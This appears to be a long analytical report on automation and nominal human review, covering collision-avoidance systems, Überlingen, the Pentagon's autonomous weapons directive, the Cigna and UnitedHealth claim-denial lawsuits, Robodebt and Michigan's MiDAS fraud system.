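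*Point of Recovery* (2016), an article in the US Air Force's magazine *Airman*, lists the collision-avoidance system's design requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that pulled up needlessly could endanger the aircraft, or annoy pilots until they switched it off. Pilots can override the system or help it pull up. The first pilot it saved pulled harder than the autopilot and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

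Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 560, which is easily good enough when the alternative is a near-certain crash. The result is little evidence of how often the system would take over needlessly in ordinary flying, so the testers also flew realistic missions to look for unwanted interventions.

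Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* repeats that count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but individual rescues are unusually easy to verify. For example, a cockpit recording confirmed that a student lost consciousness in a turn and the jet recovered from a dive that would have killed him within four seconds. These counts leave out any crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't.

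People also died because the Air Force adopted the system late. Airman reported that the technology worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme until a new analysis of accident data led it to resume the work. In 2009 Skoog counted five deaths since the start of his project that the system could have prevented.

This history fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system must prove itself before it gets authority over grave decisions. But once the system had proved itself, it got that authority, whereas the stakes argument would have kept the pilot in charge. The incentives were also better than Patriot's, because the pilot is in danger whether the computer acts wrongly or too late.

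### Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which gives pilots instructions but leaves them to fly the manoeuvre. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller may be giving instructions at the same time.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

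The controller's plan might have worked if the cargo jet had stayed level, and the TCAS plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller couldn't see what TCAS had told the pilots, and the TCAS units couldn't account for his instruction. Better judgement in one cockpit could not reliably solve this, because neither crew could be sure which instruction the other would follow.

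All crews need to follow the same rule. The rules at the time could be confusing, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation body, later made them explicit. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to redirect an aircraft that is responding to a TCAS instruction.

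Aviation regulators have given the collision-avoidance system TCAS priority over a controller, but have refused to let one pilot fly alone during cruise. These positions are consistent because choosing a diversion airport takes minutes, which gives a second pilot time to find a mistake, whereas a late correction during a TCAS manoeuvre can cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

### The Pentagon's rule for supervised weapons

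*DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). It requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before use, unless an exemption applies.

One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles or ships against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. It doesn't allow the weapons to choose people as targets. It fits systems such as Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Exempt weapons don't need the senior review, but they must still be tested.

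The delay term supports this exemption, since one operator can't judge 20 incoming missiles in a minute. But supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Air defence units had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley found had little effect because officials could consider it met if someone merely sat at the controls.

Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argued that a 2023 revision clarified the directive without changing it much. Breaking Defense reported that the new version was longer and included a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits.

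A larger change may follow. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline fell in early September, but public reports don't make clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, and he warned in a letter about shorter testing and less room for human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Congress was also considering rules, with uncertain prospects, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

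### How widely "too slow" applies

Engineers could show that pilots were too slow because they measured both the time a recovery needs and the time pilots leave themselves. The system also has just one danger to detect and one basic manoeuvre to perform, and testers could rehearse the task thousands of times. Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles meets some of these conditions. Its self-defence shot at the Tornado met fewer, because the crew had about a minute and waiting would probably have exposed the error.

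A system proven in one setting may not perform as well in another. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, studied how to bring automatic recovery to small civil aircraft. In their 53 test flights, the system rarely intervened needlessly, but the flights revealed critical deficiencies in its software. They would require that pilots be able to disconnect the system immediately.

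Organisations also set some of their own deadlines. Better identification equipment, safe corridors and earlier warning give a missile crew more time or help it use the time it has. Commanders who want to approve lists of human targets faster may be working to a timetable they set themselves, unlike a pilot in a dive. Lending software that automatically sells a borrower's collateral does have to act before prices fall further, but its designers chose how little time to allow.

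Military planners have begun to apply the argument that people are too slow to whole operations. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, described a revised Pentagon targeting doctrine approved in April. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledged serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

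The doctrine's reasoning can reinforce itself. If each side automates because the other might, both have less time to decide, and each can then truthfully say that its people are too slow. The delay term assumes the time available is fixed, so it can justify each step of that race without showing that either side ends up safer.

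## Health insurance denials: doctors who sign in seconds

A health insurer has days or weeks to decide whether to pay for a blood test, far longer than the seconds a missile crew has to approve a computer's proposal. Yet doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, reportedly spent little more than a second on each claim they refused. Patients have sued Cigna and its larger rival UnitedHealth, accusing both of letting software refuse claims that a doctor should have judged. As of September 2026 neither case had reached trial, so the evidence consists mostly of internal documents, interviews with former staff and allegations that the companies deny.

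### Why a doctor has to refuse

An insurer can refuse a claim for an administrative reason, such as an invalid billing code, or because it judges that the treatment wasn't medically necessary. Necessity is a clinical question, so many US states require a doctor employed by the insurer, known as a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on those grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply their own expertise. Federal rules impose a similar duty on Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Approvals don't need a doctor, since a mistaken approval costs the insurer money rather than harming the patient.

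Former Cigna executives said that having a nurse screen a denial and a medical director review it can cost a few hundred dollars. Paying small claims was cheaper, so Cigna often paid them without review. The rule therefore protected patients whose files no doctor opened, because refusing their claims properly would have cost the insurer more than it saved.

### Signing in batches

In 2010 Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to look for savings. His team listed tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses that would qualify each for payment. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the two codes on a claim and pays automatically if they match. If they don't, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, who signs denials electronically in batches. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. A former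 Cigna doctor described signing 50 of them in ten seconds.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum jointly reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have occupied about 75 doctors full time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 every working day. If the reporting is accurate, the doctors' sign-off was nominal, because they had neither the time nor the patients' records to make a judgement.

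An internal presentation from 2014 shows why Cigna wanted the system. Cigna was then paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nerves without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. They acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience", and Cigna added the test. A doctor's review would have cost a few hundred dollars, more than denying a claim would save, so the software made it profitable to deny claims that no one had been reviewing.

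Cigna calls the coverage a gross mischaracterisation. It says that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of those claims automatically, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. The check happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and a doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology without artificial intelligence, and its answer to the lawsuit (Cigna, 2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

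Most of this is compatible with the reporting. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that Cigna didn't pay automatically, PxDx handled about five million claims in two months, which is plausible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. Cigna's reply doesn't include its own figure for how long a doctor spends on each denial. The company told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, and declined to explain further.

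Cigna's stronger point is that the stakes are low. It says that patients whose doctor belongs to its network shouldn't receive a bill, and that a denial can be reversed. Nick van Terheyden, who did get a $350 bill for a vitamin D test, eventually had it paid. But he is a doctor, and it took an internal appeal, an outside review and about seven months.

### What the Cigna judge decided

In March 2025, a federal judge ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the lawsuit over PxDx. At that stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Cigna's plan documents promised that a medical director would decide what is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it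 kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed, holding that an insurer has not done what the plan plainly promises if an algorithm makes the decision and the director only pushes a button to approve it.

That ruling settles what the promise means, but not whether Cigna's doctors only pushed the button. The judge did look at evidence on one factual question, and agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, had not had their claims denied through PxDx. He also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, mainly because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Two plaintiffs remain, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They were due to ask the court in late October 2026 to let them represent other patients, and the trial is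 set for November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

PxDx denials come after treatment, but the allegations against UnitedHealth concern care that patients still needed, such as nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. A wrong denial of this care could do harm that later payment would not repair. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients.

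The plaintiffs, who include the estates of patients who died, sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgement and required staff to follow it under threat of dismissal. They also allege that the company knew the tool was inaccurate, because more than 90% of denied claims were reversed on appeal. Some patients went without care, which the plaintiffs say worsened their injuries or led to their deaths.

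UnitedHealth told the court in 2024 that it had not used nH Predict. Its Optum division describes the tool as a guide to planning care and says that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In its latest formal reply, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Gene Lokken, the first-named patient, had a broken leg and ankle and that it didn't cover his care after the denial. It denies the claims about the tool and disputes the reversal rates, saying that some of them appear to describe all Medicare Advantage insurers rather than its own plans.

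No court has made a finding on the 90% figure. Even if it is correct, it does not mean that 90% of denials were wrong, because patients are more likely to appeal denials they have good reason to think are wrong. The figure does suggest that the insurer's first decisions were poor in the cases that were checked again. An argument that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of a House of Representatives committee, made to Cigna in 2023 has a similar problem. ProPublica reported that she cited a reversal rate of about 80% for certain denials of advance approval and suggested that PxDx might be just as unreliable, but the 80% rate was for a different kind of denial.

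Few patients appeal. PBS cited federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. If patients won 90% of those appeals, that would show that about 0.18% of all denials were wrong, but it would reveal little about the rest. Medicare Advantage patients appeal more often, at nearer one in ten refusals of advance approval, and Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

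In February 2025 the judge in the UnitedHealth case let two of the seven claims go ahead. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) holds that federal Medicare law overrides the other five, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair practices. The two surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's written statement that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. Patients must normally complete a four-stage appeal before they can sue. The judge waived this requirement because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial after each successful appeal and paid the few insurance claims that got near the end of the process, so that no case reached a court. At that stage he had to assume these allegations were true.

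UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict on the plaintiffs' own claims. The judge refused, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on the tool, projected savings, staff pay and performance reviews. She relied partly on a 2024 Senate subcommittee report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding carries more weight than the complaint because it comes from investigators, but the increase doesn't show that the denials were wrong or that the software caused them.

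UnitedHealth has since tried to limit what it might have to pay by adding a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the addition on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

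### Why a wrong denial is cheap

Most Americans with health cover from a private employer come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). A patient who wins a claim for benefits under ERISA usually recovers only the benefit owed, sometimes with interest and lawyers' fees. The Supreme Court has held that ERISA displaces state-law claims that would allow punitive damages or compensation for harm caused by the denial. In practice this caps liability, although ERISA sets no maximum sum as nuclear law does. Courts can also order an insurer to change how it handles claims, which is part of what the Cigna plaintiffs want.

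Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims of $2,000 each, and 1% of the patients appeal and win. Suppose also that a proper review costs $300 and catches 80% of the errors.

| | Doctor signs without looking | Doctor examines each denial |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | almost nothing | $300,000 |
| Benefits paid because the doctor caught the error | $0 | $1,600,000 |
| Benefits paid after an appeal | $20,000 | $4,000 |
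| **Total cost to the insurer** | **$20,000** | **$1,904,000** |
| Loss left with patients | $1,980,000 | $396,000 |

Most of the insurer's extra cost from review is the benefits it has to pay. A reviewer who worked for free and made no mistakes would still cost the insurer $1,980 for every error caught, which is the $2,000 benefit less the $20 it would have expected to pay after appeals. An ordinary externalised cost makes a firm indifferent to errors, but here the insurer gains from them. There is therefore no claim size above which review pays for itself, and the insurer gains more from wrongly denying larger claims. If 1% of patients appeal, the insurer breaks even on a wrong denial only if each successful appeal costs it 100 times the benefit. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna expected, each would have to cost it 20 times the benefit.

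Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who wasn't involved in developing PxDx, described the logic to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Cigna says it doesn't profit from denials, because the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs. That is largely right where an employer pays the claims, and in those cases the example applies to the insurer and the employer together. But saving clients money helps an insurer sell its services, and it still has little reason to spend its own money protecting patients from mistakes.

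The example also overstates the value of review because every denial in it is wrong. If only one in ten were wrong, doctors would have to examine 10,000 denials to find the same errors, which would cost $3 million and return $1.6 million to patients. Muney's objection that manual review adds expense therefore has some merit for small bills. A five-minute check of each file is easier to justify. At $150 an hour, checking all 10,000 would cost $125,000, which would be worthwhile for insurer and patients together if it caught more than one in 16 of the errors. The dollar value of the withheld benefit also understates the harm when a patient gives up treatment.

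### Laws against the empty signature

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may still use software, but it must consider the patient's own medical history and can't rely solely on group data. The act sets no minimum time for a doctor's review. The Cigna plaintiffs already accuse the company of breaking an older California law that required a licensed physician to make these decisions. A second requirement may therefore change little unless regulators check what the doctor does.

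Other states have followed, including Texas and Maryland. Arizona's law, in force since mid-2026, addresses the problem most directly because it requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of these laws has changed practice, because the laws don't generally make insurers publish the time spent on each denial. The figure of 1.2 seconds became public only because reporters obtained internal records. State insurance laws also don't bind employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, and the UnitedHealth ruling shows how much state law Medicare Advantage insurers can avoid.

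The federal government's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a trial that began in six states in January 2026, gives reviewers a financial interest in refusal. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for selected treatments under traditional Medicare, which has mostly paid without advance approval. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. Only a clinician can refuse a request, and the treating doctor can resubmit it as often as necessary. If a company kept 15%, refusing a $2,000 procedure would earn it $300, about the cost of one thorough review in the example above. The quality adjustment and government audits therefore have to offset a strong incentive to refuse quickly.

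European law addresses nominal sign-off more directly, in decisions ranging from loans to government debt notices. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, with exceptions for some contracts, laws and cases of explicit consent. Regulators have said that the rule still applies when human review is only a token step. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

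Courts have begun to apply this. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that staff involvement in Uber's automated dismissal of some drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year the European Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely a person is to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank, which formally approves or refuses the loan, made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an estimate from a tool such as nH Predict could count as an automated decision if the people who receive its estimates nearly always follow them, but a European court would need evidence of how often they do.

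## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system: governments that removed the caseworker

Cigna kept a doctor to sign its denials, even if the signature was nominal. Michigan, between 2013 and 2015, and Australia, until 2019, let software decide that people owed money for past welfare benefits, usually without an official examining the file first. Neither system was AI in the modern sense, and the core of Australia's was dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. But both governments removed human review from consequential decisions to save money, and enough time has passed to see whom the mistakes harmed and how.

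### What Australian caseworkers did

Australia's Department of Human Services paid unemployment, student and other benefits through its Centrelink offices. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the department reduced their payments if they earned too much. It also compared these reports with the income that employers declared to the tax office. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to call witnesses, investigated the later Robodebt scheme in 2022 and 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview.

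Before the scheme, a mismatch between the two records was only a reason to investigate. Caseworkers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to supply exact pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

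In 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years, which would have taken caseworkers 43 years at the old pace. Officials estimated gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per case, and the government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The estimate also assumed that the unexamined files held debts comparable to those the caseworkers had found, although the caseworkers had taken the most promising files first and had probably already recovered most of the money.

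### Dividing a year by 26

By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office held only a total for the period the employer stated, which was often the whole financial year. If the recipient didn't supply better information, the new system spread the total evenly over that period. It inferred an overpayment in any fortnight where the average was too high for the benefit the person had received.

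Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$530 a fortnight for the second half. She correctly reports that she has no earnings. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
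|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the system assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$530 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | not applicable | A$80 |
| Alleged overpayment per fortnight | none | A$450 |

The system would bill her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, even though she owes nothing. It could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$6,435. If her employer had given the dates she worked, the system would have put all her earnings in the first half of the year and found no debt, but employers didn't have to give those dates.

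People on benefits often work for part of a year or for irregular hours, so this was common. An expert report to the Royal Commission, summarised by its writer in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, singled out students because the academic and tax years don't coincide. One of the women who challenged the scheme in court had her debt cut to A$1.48 once Centrelink asked her employers for records. A later freedom of information request showed that Centrelink had underpaid her by A$480, according to Progress in Political Economy.

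### The recipient does the checking

The department still needed someone to check the facts, and it gave that job to recipients, who had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. The department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed or wouldn't help. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, as saying that the system had shifted complex fact-finding from the department to the individual. That lowered the department's cost of review but not the total cost, since an official with the power to question employers could have found the answer more easily than a former student could.

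The system went ahead when people didn't respond. In trials in 2015 only about 40% of people made contact, and many letters went to addresses that were years out of date. Even when people did respond, if they confirmed that the annual total was right, the system averaged it without warning them that it would.

In September 2016 the department went from a limited release of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its caseworkers used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The promised savings were already shrinking, because the website worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

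### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, doubted the plan before it began, and their advice was the first of many warnings.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The budget proposal left averaging out and stated that no new law was necessary |
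| December 2016 | The press reported wrong debts, and the main welfare charities' council wrote to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme, and the department paused the online system for repairs, then resumed |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members set aside debts based only on averaging | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft advice that the law didn't permit averaging | Officials never had the advice finalised and didn't act on it |
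| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors found no legal basis for it | The department recalculated the debt in that case to zero and sought another opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averages alone couldn't prove a debt | The government ended the practice in November |

Officials also misled the Ombudsman when he investigated in 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him new legal advice that cited no authority, and explained away the 2014 advice by falsely describing how the scheme had changed. He concluded that the system followed the law, and ministers relied on his report against their critics from then on.

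The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people and concluded that the admissible evidence against the two was too weak for a prosecution.

The tribunal cases changed nothing because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so each person who won got a corrected debt and nobody else learned why. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth accuse that company of a similar tactic. The government didn't agree to a formal declaration against averaging until late 2019, when it settled a case that a second woman had brought in the Federal Court.

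### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had made a similar mistake several years earlier, but its system also accused claimants of dishonesty. In 2011 the state cut unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and set aside money for fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million and went live in October 2013. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) lists its aims as greater efficiency, less fraud and more revenue. The agency laid off many of its staff.

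MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records. If they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If no satisfactory answer came back within ten days, it could automatically conclude that the claimant had committed fraud. Fraud implies an intention to deceive, and a mismatch is poor evidence of intent because either record may be wrong or the two may cover different weeks. Many mismatches arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency averaged them over the weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have done both at once.

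The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, which turned an alleged overpayment of $2,000 into a debt of $10,000 before interest. The agency could then take wages and tax refunds. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who had collected benefits for about six months after leaving his job. In December 2014 the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it reviewed the information he had sent, found that he had been eligible all along, and returned the money.

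### The 93% error rate

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS, Michigan's fraud system, had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Testimony to the Maryland General Assembly reported an 85% error rate across a larger set of 40,195 cases decided by computer alone. Clearing someone of fraud doesn't prove that they were entitled to every payment, so these figures may overstate how many people owed nothing.

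Michigan's evidence is better than the reversal rate for UnitedHealth's denials because the state re-examined machine decisions itself instead of relying on the cases that people chose to appeal. Its auditor had earlier found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The state's re-examination found almost the same error rate.

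Part of the explanation is a fault in how the system imported data, which meant it often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Another part may be that few claimants cheat. Suppose 1% of claimants commit fraud, and a system catches 90% of them but also accuses 12% of honest people. Out of 10,000 claimants it would accuse 90 correctly and 1,188 wrongly, so 93% of its accusations would be false. These rates are invented to match the reported error rate. The Patriot missile system faced the same difficulty when most of the aircraft around it were friendly.

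At such an error rate, a $100 caseworker review that caught 80% of errors would be worth paying for if a wrong finding cost more than 100 / (0.93 × 0.8), or about $134. If the reviewer caught only 9.3% of errors, the threshold would be about $1,160, and a single false accusation could cost the claimant ten times that. But the agency took in money from false findings. The state's fund for penalties and interest held about $3 million before MiDAS and more than $69 million a year after it started.

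Involving staff wasn't enough to fix the system. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part, and overturned 47.5% of them. Its report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) said that 72% of those reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. These cases may have differed from the fully automated ones in other ways, so the figures don't show that staff halved the error rate. But a reviewer who starts from the same averaged wages as the computer will tend to repeat its mistake.

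### Seven years of litigation and a six-month deadline

Michigan corrected itself faster than Australia did. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and returned the decision to trained staff. In February 2017 it reached an agreement in a federal lawsuit that made the change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Lawyers had noticed a surge in appeals, and federal officials had raised concerns. This can fairly be counted in favor of the stakes argument, since human review was restored after errors came to light, although the pressure came from outside.

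Compensation took much longer. Bauserman and two others sued in 2015, and the state argued first that they had sued too late and then that they couldn't claim damages at all. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that claimants had six months to act from the first time the agency took their money. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), this excluded everyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015, a period that covers the first 17 months of MiDAS. One of the three original plaintiffs lost his claim as a result.

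In July 2022 the court ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. The attorney general, Dana Nessel, had appealed against such claims, although she had called the agency's conduct "egregious" while running for office (Michigan Public, 2022). She then agreed to settle for $20 million. The Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the state stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

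### Why the cost came too late to matter

The review threshold is calculated as if a loss arrived at the moment of the decision. A loss that arrives years later has less effect on the person deciding, for two reasons. One is ordinary discounting, since a dollar due in five years is worth less than a dollar today, but this effect is small. The other is that the person may have moved on by then. Suppose an official discounts future losses at 5% a year and has a 70% chance each year of still being in the post to answer for the mistake. A loss that arrives after *T* years then counts for (0.7 / 1.05)^*T* of its full size, and the review threshold rises in proportion.

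| Years before the loss arrives | Share that counts with discounting alone | Share that counts if the official may also leave | Rise in the review threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 67% | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 86% | 30% | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 78% | 13% | 7.6 times |

The 70% is an assumption, but the ministers responsible for Robodebt did change. Scott Morrison approved its development as a minister in February 2015 and was prime minister by the time refunds began in 2020. Other ministers defended the scheme in between.

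Delay also increases the number of mistakes. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule may wrong a few dozen people before a tribunal corrects her. Software repeated a misunderstanding like hers in up to 20,000 letters a week, while corrections came one at a time. In the department's figures, every false debt looked like a saving until someone overturned it.

Robodebt only loosely fits the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that people stop checking when outcomes take years to appear. From the start, checking a payslip would have exposed the error in minutes. The five-year delay came from officials ignoring or hiding what they had learned, which faster technical feedback wouldn't have done much to prevent.

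### The bill for Robodebt

On a more favourable reading of the Australian case, the cost of errors did eventually discipline the government. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action for A$112 million, including legal costs, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Royal Commission put the scheme's total cost at A$971 million and its savings at A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

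Lawyers reopened the robodebt class action in 2024 because the first settlement predated the evidence the Royal Commission uncovered. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That would bring the net loss to about A$1.04 billion, on a scheme that was supposed to supply most of a A$1.7 billion saving.

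By this reckoning, keeping the caseworkers would have been much cheaper. A$971 million is about A$1,850 for each of the 526,000 people who received unlawful debts, enough to pay an official A$60 an hour for 30 hours on every file. Any compliance programme would have required some of that money, but few files would need even three hours. A department that had foreseen the full cost would have kept its reviewers or, more likely, dropped most of the cases as not worth reviewing.

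But the department didn't foresee it, and the cost alone didn't end the scheme. Officials knew by early 2017 that the debts were often wrong and the savings overestimated, and they carried on for nearly three more years. The prospect of losing in court stopped them. If the women who sued in 2019 had accepted their corrected debts and dropped their cases, the department would have had little reason to change. The errors cost the department little for so long because the people who first paid for them were poor, scattered and often unaware that they could object.

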